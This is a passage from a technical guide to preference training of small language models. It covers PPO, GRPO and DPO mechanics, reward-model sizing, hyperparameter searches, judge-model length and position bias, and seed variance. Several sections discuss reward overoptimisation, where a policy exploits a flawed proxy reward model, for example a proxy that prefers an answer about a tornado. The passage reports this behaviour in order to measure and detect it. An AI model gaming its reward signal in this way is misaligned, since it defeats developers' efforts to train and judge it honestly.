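3. The program applies the KL penalty at every token and adds the score at the last one.
4. A critic, another model that predicts how much reward is still to come, turns these rewards into an advantage for each token. The advantage is positive if the answer went better from that token on than the critic predicted.
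5. The program makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and the others less likely. It also trains the critic to predict more accurately.

The last stage usually makes several updates on the same answers, so PPO limits how much each token's probability can gain from them. Let $\rho_t$ be the current probability of token $t$ divided by its recorded probability, and $A_t$ its advantage. PPO maximises the average of

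$$\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $\rho_t$ within the given range. With the common value $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a good token with a recorded probability of 0.10 earns nothing more once it passes 0.12. This limit starts afresh with each new batch of answers, so the policy can still drift a long way over hundreds of steps.

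Most PPO programs compute advantages by generalised advantage estimation. If $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$ and $V_t$ the critic's prediction there, then

$$A_t = \sum_{k\ge 0}\lambda^k\,\delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t$$

Each $\delta$ is a prediction error by the critic, and $\lambda$ reduces the weight of later errors. At the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, an error 100 tokens later has only 0.6% of the weight of an immediate one. The final score therefore affects the opening tokens of a long answer almost entirely through the critic's estimates, so a poor critic gives those tokens a misleading training signal.

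GRPO removes the critic. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives every token in answer $i$ the same advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.02 give the same advantages as scores of 1, 2, 2 and 3, namely −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. If a weak policy generates four answers of nearly equal quality, GRPO can amplify score differences that are mostly noise.

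### Models held in memory

A PPO run uses four models: the policy, the critic, the reference model and the reward model. The first two are in training and take about 16 bytes per parameter. The others are frozen and take 2. For a policy of 1.7 billion parameters with a critic of the same size, that gives these totals before activations:

| Held in memory | PPO, 1.7B reward model | PPO, 8B reward model | GRPO, 8B reward model |
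|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 27 GB | 27 GB | 27 GB |
| Critic | 27 GB | 27 GB | – |
| Reference model | 3 GB | 3 GB | 3 GB |
| Reward model | 3 GB | 16 GB | 16 GB |
| **Total** | **61 GB** | **74 GB** | **47 GB** |

Replacing a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model with an 8-billion-parameter one adds 13 GB of memory use, less than half of what the critic uses. A developer short of memory should therefore consider dropping the critic before shrinking the reward model.

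GRPO may, however, need closer monitoring than PPO. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) compared the two on a 9-billion-parameter policy. The benchmark results were similar, but GRPO moved the policy much further from the SFT model and lengthened its answers more. They also had to shrink negative rewards to keep GRPO stable.

### How accurate a small reward model can be

The SmolTulu project trained two reward models of 1.7 billion parameters on the same preference data, and Alrashed compared them with Tülu 3's reward model of 8 billion. One of the smaller models used a learning rate of $4\times10^{-5}$ and a batch size of 4, and the other used a learning rate of $7.5\times10^{-7}$ and a batch size of 8. The table shows how often each model gave the better of two answers the higher score. The first five rows come from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, and the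 last comes from held-out UltraFeedback pairs.

| Test | 1.7B, high rate | 1.7B, low rate | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94.1 | 83.5 | 96.3 |
| Hard chat | 43.6 | 44.7 | 55.9 |
| Safety | 75.5 | 64.6 | 84.1 |
| Reasoning | 68.0 | 54.7 | 76.5 |
| Published average | 72.4 | 58.6 | 81.3 |
| UltraFeedback pairs | 73.2 | 61.7 | 77.3 |

The published averages differ from the plain means of the four categories, which are 70.3, 61.9 and 78.2. With either calculation, the learning rate seems to matter about as much as a nearly fivefold difference in model size.

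Alrashed takes the gap between the two small models as further support for a high ratio of learning rate to batch size. A simpler explanation is that the low-rate model was undertrained. The high-rate model's learning rate was 53 times higher, and its smaller batch gave it twice as many updates. With an optimiser like Adam, training on 100,000 pairs could move a weight by at most about 1.0 at the high setting and 0.009 at the low one. A reward model has a new output layer to learn, so 0.009 may be too little. Neither setting came from a search, and the high-rate model might improve further with a better setting.

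Both small models did worse than guessing on the hard chat questions, which pair a good answer with a subtly wrong one. This is a more serious problem because PPO tends to push a policy towards answers that the reward model scores highly, so a weakness on plausible but wrong answers could do more harm than you would expect from the average score.

Models far smaller than SmolTulu can judge well within a narrow domain. *Tiny Reward Models* (Pan, 2025) starts from two encoders, of 150 and 400 million parameters, pretrained to fill in masked tokens. The prompt contains an instruction, both candidate answers and a final sentence in which the model fills in the number of the better answer. Pan first tried attaching an ordinary scoring layer, but it worked less well.

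| Model | Chat | Reasoning | Safety | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists, 400M each | 78.8 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 86.4 |
| One general model, 400M | 71.0 | 76.7 | 79.2 | 75.6 |
| Three specialists, 150M each | 73.5 | 83.3 | 78.4 | 78.4 |
| Llama 3 reward model, 70B | 89.7 | 90.6 | 92.8 | 91.0 |

The specialists came close to the 70-billion-parameter model on reasoning and safety, but not on chat. One pass of SFT on conversations raised the large specialist's chat score to 83.9. A single general model lost 11 points overall. The best settings varied widely, with learning rates from $1.5\times10^{-5}$ to $9.4\times10^{-5}$ and between 2 and 26 frozen layers, so there is no single recipe to copy from these models.

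Pan acknowledges that the comparison is uneven, because her models see both answers at once while RewardBench normally scores each alone. This also makes her models awkward to use in PPO, which needs a score for a single answer. A developer could compare each new answer with a fixed one from the SFT model, or compare all the answers in a GRPO group with one another, which takes 28 comparisons per prompt for a group of eight.

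Neither Alrashed nor Pan trained a policy against these reward models, and accuracy on fixed pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Best-of-n sampling is an intermediate test that takes little compute. The developer samples $n$ answers from the SFT model, keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, and asks an outside judge whether it is better than a randomly chosen answer. If it isn't, PPO training against that reward model is unlikely to help much.

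### Reward-model size and overoptimisation

The standard experiment on overoptimisation replaces human judges with a model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model to label pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then used each proxy to train a 1.2-billion-parameter policy. They could track true quality throughout because the gold model could score every answer.

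One of their best-of-n examples shows how a policy can exploit a proxy. The prompt asks what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, the 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which it scored at 0.23 and the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, it chose a sentence about a tornado, which it scored at 0.90 and the gold model scored at −0.34. Scores for single questions are noisy, but the averages followed a smooth curve. For reinforcement learning, the curve is $R(d) = d\,(a - b\ln d)$, where $d$ is again the square root of the KL divergence. The same curve later fitted DPO.

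Gao and colleagues could hold $a$ constant across proxy sizes, while $b$ fell steadily as the proxy grew. The gold reward peaks at $d^* = e^{a/b-1}$, where it equals $b\,d^*$, so small changes in $b$ have a large effect. In an invented example with $a = 1$, lowering $b$ from 0.5 to 0.4 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 7 to 20 and the peak reward from 1.4 to 1.8. A larger reward model therefore lets the same small policy train for longer and reach a higher gold reward.

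Noise in the proxy's scores can't explain the decline by itself. Suppose the proxy reports the true reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_X^2$ and $\sigma_Z^2$. For each point that the proxy score rises, the true reward rises on average by

$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Z^2}$$

If the noise and the true reward have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real. That fraction shrinks as noise grows but never becomes negative. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline in true reward mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn from ordinary answers that longer is better, and keep rewarding length after it stops helping.

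Their labels were cleaner than real ones, because the gold model always chose the answer that it scored higher. With ordinary preference data, Hou and colleagues found a weaker and less consistent benefit from size. They trained a 9-billion-parameter policy with reward models of 9 and 32 billion, sampling either 4 or 16 answers per prompt. These are average scores on four reasoning benchmarks and one knowledge test:

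| Training | 4 answers per prompt | 16 answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 9B reward model | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| PPO, 32B reward model | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The SFT model averaged 50.7. On AlignBench, a test of open-ended answers, the smaller reward model gave better results. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger one fitted the noise in people's preferences. A developer who cares mostly about tone and helpfulness therefore has less reason to use the largest reward model. But both of Hou and colleagues' reward models were far larger than Gao and colleagues' proxies, so the result doesn't show that a reward model of 1 billion parameters would be enough.

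### How much preference data the reward model needs

Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance, which is a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$, when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Repeating the data made little difference. Averaged over sizes, the validation loss was 0.686 after one pass over 2,000 pairs and 0.684 after four, compared with 0.655 after one pass over 8,000.

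Returns diminish quickly at larger scales. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, a 70-billion-parameter model labelled up to 300,000 pairs, and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters learned from them. The paper also proves a limit on the possible gain in true reward:

$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\;\ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of true reward among answers, $K$ the allowed KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, and $p$ the share of answers relevant to a given prompt. The intuition comes from choosing the best of $n$ random draws, which gains at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln n}$. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt.

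This square-root-of-a-logarithm pattern fitted the results at all three proxy sizes. If the gain grew exactly as $\sqrt{\ln M}$, going from 60,000 pairs to 600,000 would raise it by only 10%. The formula also implies that a policy trained with more comparisons can tolerate more drift, but the tolerable KL divergence grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experiments optimised answers using best-of-n and reweighting of the starting policy's answers, not PPO. Gao and colleagues showed that PPO uses much more KL divergence for the same improvement, so the formula can't be used to set a KL limit for a PPO run.

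When collecting more data, a developer should favour new prompts over extra answers to existing ones. Hou and colleagues tested this with reward models for maths, using up to 11,000 questions and 40 solutions to each. For the same total number of solutions, more questions gave a more accurate reward model.

### What changes with the size of the policy

Gao and colleagues also trained a 6-billion-parameter policy against the proxies they had used for the 1.2-billion-parameter policy. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less. But the gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. This held with proxies of 12 million and 3 billion parameters.

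This seems to conflict with Rafailov and colleagues' DPO experiments on Pythia, in which the smallest model overoptimised soonest. The results may be compatible because in DPO the policy also serves as the reward model, so shrinking one shrinks the other. With PPO, a developer can use a small policy with a large reward model. If this explanation is right, a small policy with a good reward model should be no more prone to overoptimisation than a large one. The evidence for that is weak, since it covers only two policy sizes, neither below 1 billion parameters.

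After the same number of steps, the 6-billion-parameter policy had a lower KL divergence than the smaller one. Copying the step count from a large model's recipe could therefore take a small policy past the peak that the large model only reached.

Increasing the KL penalty did not raise the peak gold reward in these experiments. The penalty acted like early stopping, since the gold reward at a given KL divergence was the same with or without it. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their other settings. If it holds, a developer who saves checkpoints frequently can choose PPO's β less precisely.

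Hou and colleagues also found that larger policies gain less. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement on reasoning tests fell from 4.4 points for a 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9 for a 200-billion-parameter one. A 1-billion-parameter policy might gain even more.

That trend has a limit, because a policy has to produce some good answers before training can reinforce them. *Technical Report* (2025), by researchers at the bank Morgan Stanley and the AI company Prime Intellect, describes using GRPO to train five Qwen2.5 models to write the programming language Q. Every run used a learning rate of $2\times10^{-6}$ and four answers per problem. Training improved the models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, but the 1.5-billion-parameter model usually solved fewer problems afterwards.

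The rewards came from running the code on test cases, so errors in a learned reward model can't explain the decline. The 1.5-billion-parameter model may have had too few successes to learn from. If each answer has a 2% chance of passing any tests, all four answers to a problem fail 92% of the time. When they all fail, they get the same reward, and GRPO has no training signal from that problem. The shared learning rate may also have contributed, since the team did not tune it for this model. Before a run like this, a developer can sample a few hundred answers from the SFT model and count the prompts whose answers get different scores.

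It is less clear whether small policies also lose more of their other abilities. In Hou and colleagues' PPO runs, the 9-billion-parameter policy's score on MMLU, a knowledge test, fell from 71.4 to between 69.4 and 71.1. The largest drop came with the larger reward model and 16 answers per prompt. Hou and colleagues did not repeat this test on a small policy. The decline at 1.5 billion parameters in *Technical Report* was on the task being trained, so it is not evidence of forgetting.

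### PPO at 70 to 410 million parameters

In *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, Haque, Islam and Karray (2026) ran the whole process on much smaller policies. They trained three Pythia and two SmolLM2 models on simple children's stories (TinyStories), news articles (CNN/DailyMail) and Wikipedia text (Wikitext-103), making 15 model-dataset combinations.

All 15 used the same settings except for the LoRA rank, which rose from 8 to 32 with model size. The learning rate was $2\times10^{-5}$ for SFT, $1\times10^{-5}$ for the reward model and $5\times10^{-6}$ for PPO, which ran for 250 steps of 32 answers. An automatic controller adjusted β to hold the KL divergence near a target of 6. The paper gives this target per token. If that is accurate, the penalty put almost no limit on drift, because it would allow chosen tokens to become, on average, about 400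 times as likely as under the SFT model.

The table shows how often the reward model should score a PPO answer above an SFT answer, with the SFT model's perplexity in brackets. A perplexity of 20 means the model predicts text as poorly as if it were guessing among 20 equally likely tokens.

| Policy | Stories | News | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48.6% (51) | 45.7% (70) | 48.6% (115) |
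| Pythia 160M | 52.8% (14) | 45.6% (29) | 50.5% (54) |
| Pythia 410M | 59.9% (7) | 45.9% (16) | 39.9% (25) |
| SmolLM2 135M | 53.0% (7) | 47.1% (19) | 50.3% (24) |
| SmolLM2 360M | 59.7% (5) | 50.0% (13) | 56.5% (17) |

Haque and colleagues conclude that PPO works at this scale, regardless of parameter count, if the SFT model's perplexity is below 20 and the reward model can distinguish between answers. Their comparison between model families offers some support, since on Wikipedia text SmolLM2 360M improved while the slightly larger but less fluent Pythia 410M got clearly worse.

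The threshold is a weak rule for deciding whether to run PPO. Eight combinations had a perplexity below 20, but only five of them improved. No model improved on news, however fluent it was. The threshold also comes from the same 15 runs it explains, each with one random seed. Because every combination used one learning rate and a short run, some of the models that barely changed may have needed more training.

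The reward models are a bigger problem. Haque and colleagues used the original text as the chosen answer in every pair and damaged it to make the rejected one. They cut it off halfway, shuffled its sentences, or replaced it with text from another example. The reward models therefore learned to detect damage. Their training included no pairs of intact answers that differed in quality, and nothing in it would teach them to score a true statement above a fluent false one. Because the truncated texts were half as long, the models may also have learned to give longer texts higher scores.

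No outside judge checked the results, so a win rate of 59.9% shows only that the policy got better at scoring well on this reward model. The paper's one independent measure, ROUGE-1, reflects how many words an answer shares with a reference text. ROUGE-1 fell in all three combinations with a statistically significant gain in reward. The largest drop, from 0.206 to 0.141, was for SmolLM2 360M on Wikipedia text. Sharing fewer words doesn't prove that the text got worse, but a human or AI judge would need to rule that out.

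The runs also can't separate the effect of policy size from the effect of reward-model size, because Haque and colleagues built each reward model from the policy's own SFT version. A 70-million-parameter policy, for example, learned from a 70-million-parameter reward model. This saves effort, but the hardware would allow a larger reward model, since one with 1.7 billion parameters would need only 3 GB of memory.

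The paper is more useful as a guide to software faults. In some versions of TRL, Hugging Face's training library, PPO treated the LoRA adapter as frozen, so the policy never changed even though the run appeared normal. Merging the SFT adapter into the weights and adding a new one fixed this.

Haque and colleagues also report that 16-bit arithmetic made $\rho_t$ exceed a million in the first updates of models below 200 million parameters. They switched all four models to 32-bit precision. Rounding is probably not the whole cause. In their 16-bit format, a log probability near −10 is off by at most 0.03, while a ratio of a million requires two log probabilities to differ by 13.8. Errors earlier in the calculation could contribute, as could a mismatch between how the program computes probabilities during generation and during training.

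Three safeguards kept the runs from collapsing: standardising rewards and clipping them to between −3 and 3, skipping any small batch with an average ratio above 5, and restoring the previous weights after a numerical error. With these, all 15 runs finished. The only test of the safeguards used Pythia 70M on stories and changed several of them at once, so it doesn't show which are needed.

### Warning signs during a run

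The reward reported during PPO is a poor guide to progress because the policy is trained to raise it. In Hou and colleagues' runs, it kept climbing long after scores on most reasoning tests had levelled off. A rising KL divergence is normal. Gao and colleagues found that without a KL penalty it grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling a run's length roughly quadruples it. Developers can make both measures informative by plotting them beside an outside judge's assessments of the same checkpoints.

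| What the developer sees | Likely cause | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Reward and KL divergence rise while judged quality falls | The policy is exploiting the reward model | Return to the checkpoint that the judge preferred |
| Answers grow longer along with the reward | The reward model favours length | Balance the lengths of chosen and rejected answers, then retrain it |
| The same phrases recur across different prompts | The policy is collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers | Restart from an earlier checkpoint with a lower learning rate or a higher β |
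| The policy's answers do not change at all | The adapter is frozen | Check that its weights differ after one update |
| $\rho_t$ is far from 1 at the first update | A fault in precision or software | Use 32-bit precision and compare the two probability calculations |

The last check takes almost no effort. Every ratio should be 1 before the first update, because the policy is still identical to the model that wrote the answers.

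If the policy has started to exploit the reward model, retraining the reward model on the policy's latest answers may allow further progress. Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting a run of total distance $d$ into $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, adds $b\,d\ln k$ to the final gold reward. They assumed that $a$ and $b$ stay the same at every stage and that the distances add up, but did not test either assumption. Each stage also needs fresh labels, so retraining suits a developer with an AI labeller better than one who relies on people.

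## Testing settings cheaply and choosing the final model

A search over learning rates and β values produces many versions of the same model, and the developer has to choose one. Measuring validation loss takes almost no compute, while chat benchmarks require the developer to generate answers and run a judge model on them. Mahadik and colleagues recorded both at the end of each run in their Qwen3 grid, and also tracked the benchmark scores during training. Their results show which measures can be used to pick good settings, and how early in a run.

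### Validation loss and reward accuracy

Validation loss is the DPO loss on preference pairs kept out of training. Regret measures how far a setting falls short of the best one, from 0 for the best setting to 1 for the worst. When Mahadik and colleagues picked the setting with the lowest validation loss at each model size, the mean regret was 0.50 on static benchmarks, 0.62 on chat benchmarks and 0.53 on all eleven together. A random pick would average about 0.5 if the scores were evenly spread. At 0.6 billion parameters, the setting with the lowest loss was the worst one on chat.

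One reason is that β is part of the loss. A pair with a margin of 22 (the gap between the two answers' log-probability ratios) has a loss of 0.59 at β = 0.01 and 0.35 at β = 0.04, even if the model is the same. Comparing only runs with the same β removes this problem, but the loss still ranked learning rates inconsistently, as the table below shows.

Selecting trials by validation loss worked better in an earlier search by the same team, which also used the loss to choose each new setting to try. The lowest-loss trials had a mean regret of 0.16 on static benchmarks and 0.39 on chat. At 4 and 14 billion parameters, the lowest-loss trial was also the best on static benchmarks, but at 1.7 billion it ranked 16th of 18 on chat. Those runs started from different SFT models and covered a different range of settings, so their regrets aren't directly comparable with the grid's. A developer can still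 use validation loss to spot a run that has failed outright.

Reward accuracy is the share of pairs in which the policy's log probability minus the reference model's is higher for the chosen answer than for the rejected one. β scales the margin between the two answers but doesn't change its sign, so it doesn't distort reward accuracy the way it distorts the loss. The table gives each measure's rank correlation with overall benchmark quality, comparing learning rates only within the same β. The accuracy figures come from the training pairs.

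| Qwen3 model | Lower validation loss | Higher reward accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | −0.67 | 0.95 |
| 1.7B | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.05 | −0.23 |
| 8B | 0.30 | −0.40 |
| 14B | 0.67 | 0.11 |

The correlations that make reward accuracy look like an excellent guide for the two small models are each based on only ten settings: four learning rates at β = 0.01 and three at each of the other two β values. Swapping the top two rates at β = 0.01 would lower a perfect correlation to 0.95.

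The high correlations may also arise because a higher learning rate usually fits the training pairs better, and the small Qwen3 models happened to do best near the highest rates tested. Reward accuracy would then track quality only until the learning rate became too high, and would keep rising as quality fell. The weak or negative correlations at larger sizes, where the best rates were lower, fit this explanation.

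Reward accuracy did not help Najafi and Fyshe choose β. On held-out pairs, it was highest at 0.01, the smallest value they tested, for every model from 135 million to 8 billion parameters, so a developer who relied on it would always have picked the weakest constraint on drift from the reference model.

### Chat and static benchmarks prefer different settings

In the Qwen3 grid, chat benchmarks gave more consistent rankings than static benchmarks. Mahadik and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair of benchmarks within each model size. The average ranged across sizes from 0.47 to 0.84 for chat benchmarks and from −0.10 to 0.27 for static ones. Static benchmarks can disagree without being bad tests, because they cover maths, science, common sense and following instructions, and a setting that helps with one can hurt another.

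Choosing a setting by a single static benchmark is therefore risky, and even the average of all seven often favours a setting that doesn't produce the best chat model. At 4 billion parameters, the static average favoured a learning rate five times higher than the chat average did. The developer has to decide what the model is for before the search starts, because no average is neutral. A plain average of all eleven scores includes seven static scores and only four chat scores. When the team weighted the two groups equally, the learning rate with the highest average changed at 4 and 8 billion parameters.

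For a chat assistant, a reasonable rule is to rank settings by their average on several chat benchmarks, then reject any that fall clearly below the SFT model on a static benchmark that matters for the product. The chat average is less sensitive to the choice of tests. When the team resampled the four chat benchmarks at random, the original winner on the shared grid still came first in 52% to 94% of draws, depending on model size.

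The choice of setting can matter more than the decision to run DPO at all. At 4 billion parameters, DPO gained 176 Elo points over the SFT model. If that gain refers to the best setting, the worst setting, which scored 295 points lower, would be 119 points below the SFT model and lose about two-thirds of comparisons with it.

### Why very small models are hard to judge

Mahadik and colleagues had two judge models, Qwen3-Next-80B and Gemma 4 31B, score the same answers. The correlation between the judges' overall chat rankings of the nine shared settings was 0.90 at 1.7 billion parameters, 0.98 at 4 billion, 0.90 at 8 billion and 0.95 at 14 billion. At 0.6 billion it was −0.27, which is indistinguishable from no relationship with nine settings, so a developer who used one judge at that size could have chosen a setting that the other rated mediocre.

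The team suggests that the smallest model's answers may be too similar in quality for a judge to tell apart. But random errors alone don't explain the result well, because with the Qwen judge, the four chat benchmarks agreed moderately with one another at 0.6 billion parameters, with a mean correlation of 0.47. Perhaps each judge consistently favours a different feature of weak answers across benchmarks, such as length or formatting.

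Averaging several benchmarks improved agreement between the judges at larger model sizes. At 14 billion parameters, their rankings had a correlation of 0.45 on MT-Bench alone and 0.95 on the average of all four benchmarks. At 0.6 billion, averaging didn't help because the judges disagreed most on Elo, where the correlation was −0.73. For a model this small, a developer should use two judges and have people compare a sample of answers from the leading settings. If people can't tell the settings apart either, the choice matters little, and the developer can use the static benchmarks to make it.

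### Length and position bias in judges

Judges also respond to features that have little to do with quality. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) compared judge models with human annotators in several languages. GPT-4o-mini favoured longer answers by 11.3 points more than people did, and Llama 3.3 70B by 9.9 points more. When people called a comparison a tie and the judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 68.7% of the time. Two smaller judges, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, favoured length slightly less than people did. But the average bias rose when *PRIMEAPE* excluded the three least valid judges, so a lower length bias isn't necessarily a reason to prefer the smaller two.

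Model judges' preference for longer answers can be large enough to decide which settings win a search. On one set of medical questions, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that doubling an answer's length was associated with a ranking 1.31 places better. In six-turn conversations, the difference was 3 places. Some of this preference may be deserved, since longer answers may contain more useful information. But preference training often lengthens answers, so a judge with this bias will exaggerate the benefit of training.

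A set of pairs labelled by people is enough to measure the bias. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026), which studies judges of answers about images, uses this difference:

$$\text{length bias} = \text{accuracy when the longer answer is better} - \text{accuracy when the shorter answer is better}$$

A judge that agrees with people on 80% of the pairs where they preferred the longer response, and on 60% of the pairs where they preferred the shorter one, has a bias of 20 percentage points towards length.

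The developer can then compare settings at matched lengths. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) did this for Pythia models trained to summarise Reddit posts, grouping summaries by length relative to a human-written reference. The PPO models' win rate rose with length, but the PPO models beat the SFT models in every group, so length did not account for the whole improvement.

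Length might also explain an odd result in the Llama experiments by Mahadik and colleagues. On the 8-billion-parameter model, three chat benchmarks ranked the nine settings very similarly, but the ranking from AlpacaEval, the one that corrects for length, correlated weakly to moderately negatively with theirs (−0.17 to −0.42). The team suspects the cause is AlpacaEval's format, in which the judge outputs a single token with no explanation. Comparing answer lengths across the nine settings would be an easy way to test whether length is the cause instead.

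Position bias is simpler to control. The judges in *PRIMEAPE* favoured the first answer on every criterion, so each comparison should be run with the answers in both orders. If the budget doesn't allow that, putting the candidate model's answer in the same position every time means the bias affects all candidates similarly. Their ranking may then still be useful, but their win rates against the SFT model will be too high or too low.

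### Stopping most runs early

A developer can save training time by running every setting for part of the planned length and finishing only the best. This works if the early ranking resembles the final one. Mahadik and colleagues measured the correlation between the two after about 30% of training, which was 600 updates on Dolci and 144 on UltraFeedback:

| Qwen3 model | Dolci, all eleven benchmarks | UltraFeedback, chat benchmarks |
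|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1.7B | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| 4B | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 8B | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| 14B | 0.63 | 0.65 |

The early ranking was generally more reliable for the smaller models. At 4 billion parameters, the setting that led after 600 updates on Dolci was also the best at the end. The best shared setting from the 1.7-billion model had a regret of almost 1 when used on the 4-billion model. In this case, short runs on the target model were far more useful than a finished search on the smaller one.

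The exceptions are a reason not to stop much sooner. On UltraFeedback, the chat ranking at 1.7 billion parameters after 96 updates had a correlation of only 0.08 with the final ranking, though this recovered to 0.72 by update 144. On Llama 3.2 1B, the eventual winner did not lead until update 1,400 of about 2,030. The leader after 400 updates would still have been a decent choice there, with a regret of 0.145, and on the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the leader at that point was the eventual winner.

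Each partial run should use the full run's learning-rate schedule. In the Qwen3 experiments, the rate rose for the first 10% of updates and then fell linearly to zero. After 600 updates it was still at 78% of its peak. A schedule compressed into 600 updates would have reached zero by then, and the sum of its learning rates would be a third smaller. A partial run on that schedule would therefore test a gentler setting than the developer means to use, and the developer couldn't simply continue it to full length.

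To resume a run exactly, the developer has to save the optimiser's state as well as the weights. With Adam and a 32-bit master copy of the weights, each checkpoint takes about 14 bytes per parameter, or 24 GB for a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Nine paused runs need about 214 GB of disk space.

### Variation between random seeds

Two runs with identical settings can end differently because the random seed determines the order of the data and, with LoRA, the adapter's starting values. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a LoRA fine-tuning run, changing only the seed. The variation between runs was roughly twice the usual error bar, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Small differences within the single-seed Qwen3 grid may therefore be noise.

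DPO seems fairly stable across random seeds in the few studies that repeated it on small models. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used DPO on Qwen3-4B to improve the model's descriptions of its own internal states. Over five seeds, the main score rose by 0.089 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.010. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated five training sequences with three seeds and concluded that DPO generally reduced the variation between seeds. Neither study measured the quality of ordinary chat answers.

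In Li's maths experiments, the standard deviation across three seeds at 1.5 billion parameters was 0.6 points for DPO, 0.2 for IPO and 1.8 for both KTO and SimPO. At 3 billion parameters, two DPO runs scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li takes this as a sign that stability may depend on model size. But the 3-billion-parameter model's scores depend heavily on answer format, so a small formatting change could move them by several points.

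Small policies seem to vary more between seeds when trained with PPO. Huang and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with four seeds each and a single learning rate. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted to KL divergences of around 50 and 85, and GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human-written ones less than 20% of the time. Some of these summaries ran words together without spaces. Both runs earned higher rewards than the other two of their size, so choosing the seed with the highest reward would have selected a failed model. The reward models' accuracy hardly changed between seeds at this size (62.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.2 points), so stable accuracy did not guarantee stable PPO training.

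Li also found a fault that hides this variation. The training program did not pass its seed to the component that orders the data, so DPO scored exactly 51.18% with three supposedly different seeds. With the fault fixed, the average was 49.08%. The fault also weakens Li's comparison of 20 preference losses, because 12 of them ended with identical training losses in all five runs.

If one setting's scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $s$, the difference between two settings with $n$ seeds each has a standard error of

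$$s\sqrt{2/n}$$

If the standard deviation across seeds is $s = 0.6$ points, three seeds per setting give a standard error of 0.5 points for the difference between two settings, so a difference of 1 point would be meaningful. With $s = 1.8$, the same precision takes about 26 seeds per setting, which few developers can run. Picking the best of several noisy scores also tends to overstate the winner's performance. If nine settings were equally good and each was run with one seed at $s = 0.6$, the top score would be about 0.9 points above their true average. The winner therefore needs a new test with fresh seeds and prompts before anyone reports its score.

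### A worked search at 1.7 billion parameters

Suppose a developer has an SFT model of 1.7 billion parameters, a preference dataset the size of Dolci and enough memory for full training. The small Qwen3 models did best at relatively high learning rates, and the evidence on β is divided between 0.01 and 0.1. Nine settings can cover both, with learning rates of 4, 8 and $16\times10^{-6}$ combined with β values of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. A batch size of 128 keeps these rates comparable with the published grid. The search then goes as follows:

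1. Start all nine runs with the full schedule and pause them at 30%.
2. Score the paused models on several chat benchmarks, using two judges and both answer orders, and on the static benchmarks that matter.
3. Finish the three best. If third place is nearly a tie, take the setting with the lower learning rate, since it may simply be learning more slowly.
4. Compare the finished models with one another, with their own earlier checkpoints and with the SFT model.
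5. If the best learning rate or β is at the edge of the grid, test the next value beyond it.

The training cost, in full runs, is

$$9\times0.3 + 3\times0.7 = 4.8$$

instead of nine. Mahadik and colleagues used 315 H100-hours to train ten settings at this size, where one H100-hour is one H100 card running for one hour. At their average of 31.5 per run, the search takes about 151 H100-hours, against 284 for nine full runs. The saving of about 132 hours is enough to repeat the two best settings with two more seeds each:

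| Stage | Full runs | H100-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Nine settings to 30% | 2.7 | 85 |
| Three of them to the end | 2.1 | 66 |
| Two new seeds for each of the two best | 4.0 | 126 |
| Total training | 8.8 | 277 |

Evaluation adds to the training time. At 1.7 billion parameters, the team spent more hours on evaluation than on training, 356 against 315, because they scored checkpoints throughout every run and used two judges. If they scored all eleven checkpoints of each run, evaluating one checkpoint took about 3.2 hours. The same calculation for their UltraFeedback runs gives 0.8 hours. The search above needs 17 evaluations, including one of the SFT model, so evaluation would add roughly 13 to 55 hours. Scoring extra checkpoints of the finalists to look for an early peak would add more.

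Pausing runs is less worthwhile with a small dataset. On 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs, nine full runs at this size took only 49 H100-hours, and stopping six of them early would have saved about 23. Since the early ranking was also less reliable there, finishing all nine may be simpler.

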